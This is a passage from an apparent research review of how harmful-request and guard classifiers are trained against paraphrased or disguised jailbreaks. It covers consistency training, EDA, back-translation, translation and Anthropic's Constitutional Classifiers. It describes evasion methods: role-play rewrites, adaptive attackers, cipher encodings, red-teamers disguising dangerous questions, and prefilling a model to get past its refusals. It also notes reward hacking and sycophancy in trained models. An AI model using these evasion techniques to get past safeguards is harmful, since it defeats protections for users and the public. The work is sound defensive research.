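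The average can also fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a constant, which can bring scores closer to 0.5 but never moves one across it. Pinneri and Louizos explain that it therefore can't remove a flip. Yet it cut Llama Guard 3 8B's average from 44.53% to 20.31%, more than the training did, by moving texts from one group to another.

The rates split at 0.5 don't have this problem. They improve less for texts rated unsafe, falling from 59% to 50% for Llama Guard 3 8B, and they rise for texts rated safe in five of the six models. The rise matters because most of the texts seem to be rated safe. One published rate for Llama Guard 3 8B is 0.05%, which requires at least 1,800 texts rated safe, whereas the 59.09% rate for texts rated unsafe would result from 13 flips among 22 texts. If 2,000 texts were rated safe and 22 unsafe, about 24 texts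 would have had a flip before training and 43 afterwards. These counts are only a reconstruction and assume that training left the split unchanged, but they suggest that the total number of inconsistent verdicts may have risen.

A guard model can flip more often without being worse. A model that passes nearly all of these texts flips rarely, and one trained to flag more of them will probably give paraphrases of the same text different labels more often. The gains on BeaverTails suggest that Llama Guard did improve, but Pinneri and Louizos did not compare the models at the same false-positive rate. The gains for ShieldGemma are also weak evidence of improvement, because always choosing the more common label would give an accuracy of at least 50%.

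Training also changed how well the scores matched the models' accuracy. The average mismatch fell from 0.26 to 0.18 for Llama Guard 3 8B but rose from 0.09 to 0.13 for Granite Guardian 8B. A developer would therefore need to set the threshold again after training.

### Pirates, lawyers and Shakespeare

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the consistency extended beyond the training paraphrases by rewording responses in four unseen styles: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The table shows the flip rates before and after training, grouped by the score of the original text.

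| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.33% → 37.04% | 84.21% → 74.58% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.85% → 27.27% | 91.30% → 82.26% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.00% → 16.67% | 68.94% → 72.03% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.27% → 16.67% | 88.08% → 78.39% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31% → 18.18% | 84.44% → 55.96% | 9.69% → 3.97% |
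| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55% → 25.00% | 90.70% → 56.34% | 11.52% → 10.18% |

Flip rates fell in 14 of the 18 cases, including all six for texts that the models had confidently rated unsafe. This is encouraging because a change of style might otherwise get those texts past the guard. But the rates for confidently safe texts rose in both Llama Guard models and in Granite Guardian 8B, where the rate for ambiguous texts also rose slightly. After training, Granite Guardian 8B changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the texts it had confidently rated safe.

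Some of those flips may be correct, if the model had missed something harmful in the original. Others are probably false alarms caused by odd phrasing. Bassani and Sanchez found that Granite Guardian models flagged nearly all harmless prompts written in look-alike characters, so guard models may tend to treat unusual text as unsafe.

Scores can also move much closer together without the verdicts agreeing. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B gave a statement against displaying the Mexican flag in the United States a safety score of 0.21, and its pirate version 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap shrank from 0.64 to 0.12, but the model still passed one version and flagged the other.

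The test paraphrases were in new styles, but Pinneri and Louizos warn that they may still share patterns with the training paraphrases, and recommend testing on text reworded by people. The tests also didn't include a search for the paraphrase most likely to evade each guard model. Finally, the results may not carry over to requests, because the tests used responses, which often contain the harmful content outright.

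### Consistency training for chat models

Other researchers have applied consistency training to the chat model that answers the request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, started with harmful requests and added jailbreak text to them, such as instructions to play a role. They kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. They then trained the model in one of two ways:

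- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has the model answer the plain request, then trains it to give the same answer to the altered one.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the altered request to match those on the plain one.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one collection of harmful requests. Averaged over two collections, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after activation consistency training (ACT). But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that looked harmful. The model answered 75.5% of these prompts after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they did not include any.

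Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the plain request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied ACT and BCT to models they had first trained to misbehave. The methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task, by 55 and 49 percentage points respectively. But they increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes, by 19 and 10 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy was more stable across prompts than reward hacking, so the models' own answers reinforced it. If a guard model misses a harmful topic however people phrase it, that error could persist in the same way.

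The results also depend on what a developer chooses to make consistent. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that BCT on jailbreaks also made a model less sycophantic. BCT nearly eliminated the signs of distress the model showed after users repeatedly rejected its answers, whereas three methods that match internal states made them worse.

### A test with an attacker who adapts

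BCT trains on answers that the model wrote in advance. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found that this can lead a model to memorise the surface form of its training examples. In their alternative, OPCT, the model writes a fresh answer to the altered request $\tilde{x}$ at each step. A frozen copy of the model, which sees only the plain request $x$, then scores each token $y_t$ of that answer. The training reduces the difference

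$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ the frozen copy. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.8. If the frozen copy gives that word a probability of 0.01, the difference is $\ln 80 \approx 4.4$, a strong push away from starting that way.

For the jailbreak test, Han and colleagues trained three chat models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a rewritten version. Some rewrites changed far more than a synonym swap would. For example, a request for a tutorial on selling counterfeit goods became a request to describe how a character in a novel makes replicas to save their family from poverty.

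They tested the models on fixed rewrites of new requests and then against an adaptive attacker, a 7-billion-parameter language model that they trained separately against each defended model. The attacker received the replies to its failed attempts and had up to 40 tries per request. The table gives the share of requests for which an attack worked, along with accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

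| Chat model | Training | Fixed rewrites | Adaptive attacker | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
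| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% |

BCT and OPCT looked about equally good on the fixed rewrites, but the attacker found weaknesses in both Qwen models after BCT and almost none after OPCT. Finding so few weaknesses after OPCT is much stronger evidence of robustness than a low flip rate on random paraphrases, although a more capable attacker might still succeed.

The perfect result for gpt-oss-20b after BCT means little, because the training had wrecked the model's ability to answer science questions. OPCT did less damage, but the word "minimal" in the title understates the loss for Qwen3-8B, which dropped 19 points on GPQA and 22 on a mathematics test. In a separate experiment, OPCT reduced average sycophancy from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on fixed answers reduced it to 11.2%.

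### What a request classifier could borrow

The most useful idea for a classifier is to take the target score from a version that the developer trusts. If a developer writes veiled versions of a blunt harmful request, the classifier is most likely to get the blunt one right. If the classifier flags it, that version's score can be the target for the others. In the example with safety scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, if the blunt version scored 0.05, the target would be 0.05 instead of the 0.75 that the skew-aware rule gives, and training would teach the classifier to catch all five.

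If the developer rewords only harmful requests, the classifier can lower its loss by flagging anything indirect. The developer should therefore reword harmless requests in the same styles, check that the classifier passes the plain versions, and then train it to score the reworded versions as it scores the plain ones.

The advantage of OPCT itself may not carry over to guard models. OPCT trains a chat model on its own long answers, which covers the mistakes the model actually makes while writing them. A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has no intermediate steps to correct, though one that writes out its reasoning first might benefit. A chat model can also stop partway through its answer when it recognises where a story is heading, while an input guard has to decide from the request alone.

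A developer could still train an adaptive attacker against the classifier, as long as an attack counts as successful only when it gets past the classifier and obtains the harmful help from the chat model behind it. None of these studies tested a classifier with consistency training this way, so its resistance to a determined search for paraphrases is unknown.

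## Synonym swaps and back-translation in harmful-request classifiers

Few researchers have trained a classifier for prompts to AI systems on synonym swaps, random edits or back-translations and reported enough for readers to judge the effect. Most of them measured how well the classifier detects harmful text in general. None tested it against an attacker who searched for rewordings that get past it.

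### Better ranking, lower F1

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *HarmAug*. They wanted a guard model small enough for a phone, so they used distillation, training DeBERTa-v3-large, a 435-million-parameter relative of BERT, to imitate Llama Guard 3 8B. The small model learned from the labels in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and from the larger model's scores. They trained one version on the original data alone and another on the original data plus EDA copies.

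A third version used HarmAug, the researchers' own method, which generates new requests instead of rewording existing ones. Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, wrote 100,000 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 labelled them. Gemma usually refuses this task, so the researchers started its reply with an agreeable phrase, which raised the share of successful attempts from 13% to 97%.

The table gives averages over three training runs. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless texts across all thresholds.

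| Test set | F1, no augmentation | F1, EDA | F1, HarmAug | AUPRC, no augmentation | AUPRC, EDA | AUPRC, HarmAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.709 | 0.686 | 0.724 | 0.787 | 0.839 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.612 | 0.596 | 0.628 | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.838 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.751 | 0.728 | 0.758 | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.827 |
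| Average | 0.727 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.836 |

EDA lowered F1 on three of the four test sets, but it raised AUPRC by five points on OpenAI Moderation and three on ToxicChat. The classifier sees only a prompt in those two sets, and a prompt with an answer in the other two. F1 depends on the classification threshold, but AUPRC does not. EDA seems to have improved the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts but shifted their scores, so the old threshold no longer suited them. Resetting the threshold might therefore make EDA worth keeping, even where a comparison of F1 alone would rule it out.

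The better ranking is some evidence that random edits can help a pretrained classifier with prompts from unfamiliar sources. Distillation may have limited the damage from false labels, because Llama Guard can give a low score to a copy that an edit has made harmless. Lee and colleagues did not train a version on unedited duplicates, so part of the gain may come from extra training.

Lee and colleagues also tried five other language models to write new requests, and concluded that generated requests beat EDA whichever model writes them. This is true of F1, but on average AUPRC only Gemma, the model used in the main results, had a clear lead. Of the other five, four beat EDA by less than one point and one did slightly worse.

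These results mostly measure detection rather than robustness to paraphrase, because none of the four test sets pairs a request with a reworded version of itself. The researchers tested published jailbreak attacks only on the HarmAug version and Llama Guard 3. Both models detected several of the attacks well but failed on CipherChat, which encodes requests as character codes, with an AUPRC below 0.5. Training on 100,000 varied requests had not prepared the smaller HarmAug model for this new kind of disguise, but further training that included 25 encoded examples raised its AUPRC above 0.9. All 25 examples were harmful, so the model may just have learned to flag encoded text.

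### Detectors without a control run

Developers often use these methods without measuring their effect. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model, lists typos, disguised spellings, word-level paraphrases and reordered sentences among the alterations in the model's training data. The paper credits these alterations with making the model more resilient to adversarial manipulation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GenTel-Safe*, had seen prompts get past detectors after someone added meaningless characters or deleted words. They therefore trained their own detector, GenTel-Shield, on copies made with EDA's four edits and on rewrites by a language model. GenTel-Shield is designed to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is text meant to override an AI system's instructions. It therefore often targets the text around a harmful request rather than the request itself, and a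 plain question about a neighbour's lock has no such text around it.

GenTel-Shield correctly classified 97.6% of the prompts in a jailbreak test, compared with 94.7% for the best of seven other detectors. But Li and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without augmentation, and the detectors also differ in their training data and underlying models, so the comparison doesn't show how much augmentation helped. The test also doesn't isolate performance on unfamiliar rewording, because the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the test's attack templates and the training data also contained rewrites by a language model.

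Another of their tests combined 1,405 jailbreak prompts from an outside collection with 9,500 harmless instructions. The published table lists GenTel-Shield's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) as 99.6% and its recall (the share of attacks it caught) as 82.7%. These two figures must be swapped, because only the reverse gives the published accuracy of 97.3%. GenTel-Shield therefore caught 99.6% of the jailbreaks and flagged about 3% of the harmless instructions. That is a good result, but some of the jailbreaks may have been in its training data, which came partly from Reddit and a website that collects jailbreaks. Li and colleagues say only that they kept the training data separate from their own benchmark.

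Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, translated prompts into Spanish and back, then replaced some words with synonyms. They chose this order because back-translation tends to simplify a prompt and the synonyms restore some variety.

Their best classifier, a fine-tuned BERT, missed 1.7% of jailbreaks of known types, averaged over 30 random splits of the data. They then held out one type at a time:

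| Type absent from training | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| Character role play | 4% |
| Superior model | 0% |
| Sudo mode | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 8% |

The only evidence that augmentation contributed to these results is a one-sentence statement, without figures, that accuracy improved in early experiments when synonym replacement followed back-translation. It is unclear whether the comparison was with no augmentation, back-translation alone or the reverse order.

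Hawkins and colleagues also do not say whether they split the data before altering it. If they split it afterwards, many test texts may have had another version in the training set, and the 1.7% would partly reflect memorization of the training data.

The held-out types have a similar weakness. A classifier that was just over 80% accurate assigned types to most of the jailbreaks, so some prompts of the held-out type were probably mislabeled and stayed in the training data. A prompt could also belong to several types.

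Even with perfect labels, a new type of jailbreak is different from a new wording of an old one. Jailbreaks of different types share a lot of vocabulary, and the most common keywords in this collection include "openai", "ethics" and "guidelines". A classifier that used only word frequencies caught 95.7% of the known types. Someone rewording a jailbreak to evade such a classifier would start by removing those words. The study did not test this kind of rewording.

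### A gain that is partly a lower threshold

Hate speech detection offers a better-controlled comparison on a related task. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) started with 1,000 social media posts and added about 30,000 texts from EDA, from four language models in 16 setups, or from equal mixtures of the two. As a control, they repeated the original posts until the set was equally large.

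The table gives the results for DeBERTa, averaged over five runs. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

| Added training data | Macro F1 | F1, hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.773 | 0.652 |
| Plain duplicates | 0.773 | 0.653 |
| EDA copies | 0.799 | 0.714 |
| Generated posts, 16 setups | 0.774–0.798 | 0.652–0.700 |
| EDA copies and generated posts, 16 setups | 0.777–0.805 | 0.698–0.722 |

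Duplicates did not improve these two scores, so extra training does not explain EDA's gain. In the control by Radliński and colleagues, by contrast, duplicates gave most of the improvement. EDA also did better than every setup that used generated posts alone. Casula and Tonelli emphasise that mixtures can do better than EDA, but ten of the 16 had a lower F1 for hateful posts, and the best gained only 0.8 points.

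However, the EDA copies also changed the class balance. About 26% of the source posts are hateful, and the duplicates should have kept roughly that share. Half of the EDA copies were hateful, which tends to make a classifier flag more posts.

The published scores suggest that easy data augmentation (EDA) made the classifier catch more hateful posts but also flag more harmless ones. If 26% of the test posts were hateful, the two F1 scores imply that the classifier caught about 59% of hateful posts and flagged 8% of harmless ones without augmentation. With EDA, it caught about 80% and flagged 15%.

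Lowering the original classifier's threshold would also have caught more hateful posts and flagged more harmless ones. If its scores for hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 15% of the harmless posts would catch about 74% of the hateful ones. By this rough estimate, a lower threshold alone could account for about two thirds of the increase from 59% to 80%. The rest may be a real benefit from EDA. Training a classifier on duplicated posts with the same class balance as the EDA copies would have settled the question.

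EDA's gains were larger on HateCheck, whose short template sentences differ from most social media posts. F1 rose from 0.10–0.25 to 0.40–0.64, depending on the group targeted. This is consistent with random edits helping a classifier handle unfamiliar phrasing, but the scores would also rise if the classifier flagged more sentences overall.

### Translations as training data

The closest thing to a proper test on prompts concerns translation into other languages. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 300 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts in English and set aside 60 of the 600 for testing before altering any. A language model translated the other 540 into ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Burmese. They translated the 60 test prompts with Google Translate and checked the results by hand, which gave 330 jailbreaks and 330 harmless prompts in 11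 languages.

The program uses back-translation only as a check, translating each new version back into English and discarding it if the meaning has changed. It then sends the rest to a chat model, which must still give an equivalent answer to a harmless prompt and a harmful answer to a jailbreak.

The second check is strict. The published totals imply that the program kept a translation for 73% of the possible combinations of harmless prompt and language, but for only 36% of those with a jailbreak. The check keeps attacks that work, whereas a filter based on an existing guard model keeps only what that model already flags.

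Jiang and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the translations. Their own classifier, MLJailDe, is a DeBERTa model trained with an extra penalty that pulls the internal representations of jailbreaks together and pushes those of harmless prompts away. The counts below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Jailbreaks caught (of 330), without → with translations | Harmless prompts flagged (of 330), without → with translations |
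|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe | 35 → 321 | 1 → 1 |
| DeBERTa, ordinary training | 156 → 320 | 5 → 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 132 → 297 | 30 → 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46 → 225 | 35 → 21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 115 → 116 | 40 → 65 |

MLJailDe's false positives are equal in the two runs, so a shift in the scores cannot explain its gain. Extra training cannot explain it either. Training on the 540 English prompts takes about 180 steps with the reported batch size and number of passes, but on the larger set MLJailDe reached an F1 of 93.5% after two passes, or about 110 steps.

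The final F1 of 98.5% is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the peak of a curve the researchers plotted on the test set. Two passes later, the score was 91.1%. But the difference between 35 and 321 is far too large for this to matter much.

When MLJailDe trained on unchecked translations, it caught 325 jailbreaks but flagged 17 harmless prompts. Checking the translations removed 16 of those false alarms, but MLJailDe then missed four more jailbreaks. This supports the first premise of the argument for augmentation, that altered copies have to keep their label.

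The researchers also left one language at a time out of training. MLJailDe still detected between 83% and 100% of the jailbreaks in the omitted language, and Burmese was the hardest. This is a rare case of a classifier generalizing to a transformation absent from its training.

This is still a result about languages, because most of the classifiers trained only on English already did well on the English prompts, so the gain came almost entirely from the other ten languages. When trained without translations, MLJailDe caught 35 jailbreaks, which could be little more than the 30 English ones in the test. The experiment didn't include reworded English prompts, so it doesn't show whether training on translations would help a classifier catch a jailbreak rephrased in English.

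### Rewording prompts as they arrive

Some defences apply the same tools to incoming prompts instead of training data. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on chat models, tests one that replaces words in a prompt with synonyms before the model reads it. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 22% | 0% | 21% | 24% |
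| GCG | 11% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Jailbreak templates from a website | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search | 2% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

*JailbreakBench* calls the synonym-substitution defence "surprisingly effective". It probably works because many attacks depend on an exact string of text, and replacing a few words with synonyms can break them. This result isn't evidence about training a classifier on synonyms. The benchmark also used attacks prepared against the undefended model, so the attacker had no chance to adapt to the defence.

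A fluent paraphrase should survive this treatment better than an optimised string. If the defence replaces "deadbolt" with "bolt" in the question about the couple next door, the question still works. PAIR, which uses a language model to write attacks in ordinary sentences, kept the highest success rate on every model except Llama 2, where all four attacks failed. This result is consistent with that expectation, although the attacks may also have differed in strength before the defence was applied.

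*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) proposes another defence at this stage. The chat model drafts an answer, and a language model then guesses which request would have produced it. The paper calls this guessing step "backtranslation", although it involves no second language. If the chat model refuses the guessed request, the system refuses the original too. For the question about the couple next door, the draft might explain how to defeat a deadbolt without a key, and the guessed request might ask for that directly.

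This approach could catch a paraphrase that hides its purpose, because the answer may reveal that purpose more clearly than the question does. It fails if the guess leaves out the harmful intent or if the chat model would not have refused the blunt request. A wrong guess can also make the system refuse a harmless prompt.

### The missing experiment

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have tested whether synonym swaps or back-translation make a harmful-request classifier harder to evade by paraphrase. The closest studies each lack at least one control.

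| Study | Run without augmentation | Held-out rewordings in the test | False positives held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | yes | no | no, but AUPRC needs no threshold |
| Li and colleagues | no | translations only | no |
| Hawkins and colleagues | no figures | new attack types only | no |
| Casula and Tonelli | yes, and duplicates | HateCheck sentences, not rewordings | no |
| Jiang and colleagues | yes | new languages only | equal by chance for MLJailDe |

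The experiment would start with one pretrained model and one set of labelled requests, split into training and test requests before any program alters them. The researchers would train the model on the originals alone and on the originals plus either duplicates, synonym swaps, edits of all four EDA types, or back-translations. Every enlarged set would have the same size and share of harmful requests. This would separate the effect of new wording from the effects of longer training and a different class balance.

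A further version of each augmented set would contain only copies whose labels people had checked. If classifiers trained on the unchecked copies did worse than those trained on the checked ones, false labels would be the cause. If both failed in the same way, the cause would be edits that produce too narrow a range of paraphrases.

Each classifier would then face four tests:

- The same kind of edit on new requests. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crimes under US law, shows how to build such a test. It expands its questions to 2,639 by swapping synonyms for 30 common words and then back-translates the result.
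- Rewordings by people who know the aim of the request but avoid its obvious words, as in the question about the couple next door.
- Harmless near-twins, such as the question about the asker's own door, together with harmless requests that people have reworded in the same styles as the harmful ones.
- A search against each classifier separately, with the same number of tries per request and a chat model behind the classifier to confirm that each evasion still gets the harmful help.

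Each classifier's threshold would have to give the same false-positive rate on a separate set of harmless requests, some of them reworded. That set has to be large. With 1,000 requests and a target of 1%, the threshold depends on ten texts, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000 requests, the range narrows to 0.8–1.2%. A target of 0.1%, like the one for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, would need about ten times as many requests for the same relative precision.

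The set of harmful requests can be smaller because every classifier is tested on the same ones. If one classifier catches 60% of the rewordings, another catches 65%, and they disagree on 15%, about 470 requests would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

Results also vary between training runs. Over three runs, the F1 score of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* on disguised text had a standard deviation of 0.011, almost as large as the average drop in F1 that EDA caused in the HarmAug comparison. Each version of the classifier would therefore need several training runs.

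One test set should stay unused until the model is finished. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a single run of its finished model on such a set. The model flagged 56% of the harmless chatbot answers in that set, compared with 4% in a set used during development. The reserved answers were also unusually difficult, because they were role-play replies to jailbreak attempts.

Much of this would take little work, because Lee and colleagues have already trained DeBERTa three times without augmentation and three times with EDA. Running those six models on reworded ToxicChat prompts, with thresholds reset to give equal false-positive rates, would be a first test of whether training on random edits improves robustness to paraphrase.

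## Paraphrases and transformations written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole request at once. For example, a developer can ask it to rewrite "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" without the words "pick", "lock" and "neighbour's", while still making clear that the door belongs to someone else who has not agreed. The result might be the question about the couple next door and their deadbolt, which synonym swaps would never produce. The model can change the grammar, tone and surrounding story together, and unlike a translation program, it can follow instructions about which facts to keep.

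There is a practical obstacle. Most chat models refuse to write harmful requests, so developers usually turn to models without that training.

### Paraphrases against cheaper edits

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, trained small classifiers 267,300 times to find out when language models are worth their extra cost. Their six datasets covered news topics, opinions and users' intentions. They tested paraphrasing, inserting words and replacing words, comparing an older method for each with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B.

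Paraphrasing was most often the best use of a language model, and inserting words chosen by BERT was most often the best of the older methods. Paraphrasing clearly outperformed insertion only with 5 to 20 original examples per class. Where it helped, it raised accuracy relative to insertion by 2% to 17% with that many examples, and by 0.5% to 6% with 30 or more.

Better pretraining also reduced the advantage of paraphrasing. When Cegin and colleagues trained all of a classifier's parameters, paraphrasing was significantly better in 101 of 347 comparisons for BERT, but in only 51 of 380 for RoBERTa. Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference. This fits Longpre and colleagues' earlier finding that RoBERTa gains little from augmentation.

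The researchers also read a tenth of the generated texts. All the language models' paraphrases kept their labels, compared with 98% to 99% of back-translations and 95% to 97% of texts with inserted or replaced words. About 80% of the back-translations were duplicates. Paraphrases may not preserve the labels of harmful requests as reliably, because a paraphrase is unlikely to turn a sports story into a business story, but the label of the lock question depends on a single word.

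A newer comparison, Inoshita's *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026), is less favourable to language models. It tested 11 augmentation methods on seven datasets, and none of the six that used a language model did significantly better than EmbSMOTE, which writes no new text. EmbSMOTE represents texts as points, picks a point between two texts of the same class, and adds another copy of the real text nearest to that point, so it is close to plain duplication.

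EmbSMOTE's lead grew as the classes became more unequal in size, reaching about six points of macro F1 on a dataset with 28 emotions. The variety of the new texts had almost no relation to the classifier's results. But the test sets contained ordinary text, and variety could matter much more for text that someone has reworded to evade the classifier.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The largest published use of such rewriting in a harmful-request classifier comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to read users' messages and another to read the chat model's answers as it writes them. They produced most of the training data in three steps:

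1. They wrote a "constitution", which lists restricted and permitted topics. In the version for chemical weapons, producing a controlled agent is restricted and explaining school chemistry is permitted.
2. A language model trained to be helpful without refusing wrote requests on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals.
3. They transformed the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the chat model) and applying known jailbreaks. They also combined these transformations.

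Combinations greatly increase the number of possible disguises. Ten transformations applied two at a time, for example, give 90 ordered pairs.

To check the altered prompts in their tests, Sharma and colleagues gave each one and its original to a model that does not refuse, and discarded the altered prompt if the two answers had too little in common. "How can I choose the lock on my neighbour's door?" would fail this check, because the answer would be about buying hardware.

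### Thousands of disguises for ten questions

The main test used ten questions about chemical weapons and many attempts to disguise them. Of these attempts, 5,681 used jailbreaks and transformations absent from the training data, including some designed to beat classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with the two classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

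This is good evidence that classifiers trained this way can recognize harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. But we can't attribute the result to augmentation alone, because the comparison was with a system that had no classifiers. The guarded system also benefited from the constitution, large collections of harmless text and a capable pretrained model. The comparison doesn't show how many attempts the same classifiers would have stopped if they had been trained without any transformations.

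The classifier that reads answers also contributed to the 95% figure, so that figure overstates what a classifier that reads only requests would catch. The answer classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on familiar ones, and Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The new transformations altered the requests, so the answers were not necessarily unfamiliar. Some of the jailbreaks also made the chat model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

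All the attempts also concern the same ten questions, so they test many ways of disguising a request on a narrow range of topics. False positives were concentrated near those topics. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of user conversations about chemistry, which the chat model had not refused. This was about nine times the increase on general traffic.

### The effect of more transformations

Sharma and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of augmentation in one experiment, where they varied the number of transformations used in training and measured the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The true-positive rate generally rose with the number of transformations. They used a quarter of the full training data, apparently the same amount each time, so the improvement probably came from the variety of the data rather than its quantity.

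However, the result covers all the transformations together. Most of the gain may come from translation and jailbreak templates, in which case a classifier would be little better at catching a plain English paraphrase. Separate runs for each kind of transformation would show whether this is the case.

Larger classifiers and more training data also raised the true-positive rate. For the classifier that reads requests, larger models had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attempts. Classifiers built from a model with only general pretraining did better than those built from one that Anthropic had already trained to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues think the harmlessness training gave the model its own idea of harm, which conflicted with the constitution.

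### Training data that hurt and data that helped

Sharma and colleagues also had a language model invent new attacks for the training data. Many of these attacks produced answers that did not address the original harmful question, and training on such attacks lowered the classifiers' performance. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a direct answer to the question.

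To balance the attacks, they generated harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. In preliminary experiments with the chemical-weapons classifiers, these questions were too close to the restricted topics and added noise. The researchers trained the final version without the attacks or the harmless questions.

This seems to conflict with the benefit of nearly identical requests with opposite labels. Label quality may explain the difference. A question about the asker's own door is clearly harmless, but a machine-written question about a restricted chemical may be harmful or harmless. If it is wrongly labelled "harmless", the classifier learns to pass requests it should block.

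Adding data on clearly permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers already had a fixed collection of harmless texts. Harmless examples can help catch attacks because they affect where the developer can set the threshold. For example, if 1% of harmless requests score above 0.9, a developer who allows a 1% false-positive rate must set the threshold at 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on more harmless data lowers the scores so that only 1% of harmless requests score above 0.6, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.6 and block the same attack.

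The permitted data consisted of harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects outside chemistry. Removing any of these groups made the classifiers worse. The harmful subjects count as permitted because these classifiers are meant to block only chemical weapons content, so they should pass the question about the neighbour's lock. A general harmful-request classifier has to separate harmful from harmless requests in many subjects at once, which may be harder.

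Sharma and colleagues warn that they did not test all their practical advice in controlled experiments, but the 40% improvement comes from a direct comparison with and without the data.

### People who paraphrase

Before building the chemical-weapons classifiers, Anthropic had people attack a prototype that covered several kinds of weapon. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of a set of dangerous questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a classifier that strict is much easier to make robust.

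Paraphrase was still one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports. Participants made dangerous questions look innocent, for example by replacing a poison's name with a general word for that type of substance. The other strategy was to ask for very long answers, which were likely to cover more of the points the graders were looking for. Sharma and colleagues argue that both strategies exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers, since the answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted.

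A sample of the participants' prompts offers some support for this. A model not trained to refuse gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them, apparently because many of the rewordings had changed the question too much to be useful. The ordinary chat model gave such an answer to 14%. Adding the classifier that reads requests cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

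Training on paraphrases therefore did not stop people from using paraphrase against the system. It may have forced them to ask vaguer questions that got poorer answers, but confirming that would require a prototype trained without paraphrases.

### The 2026 successor

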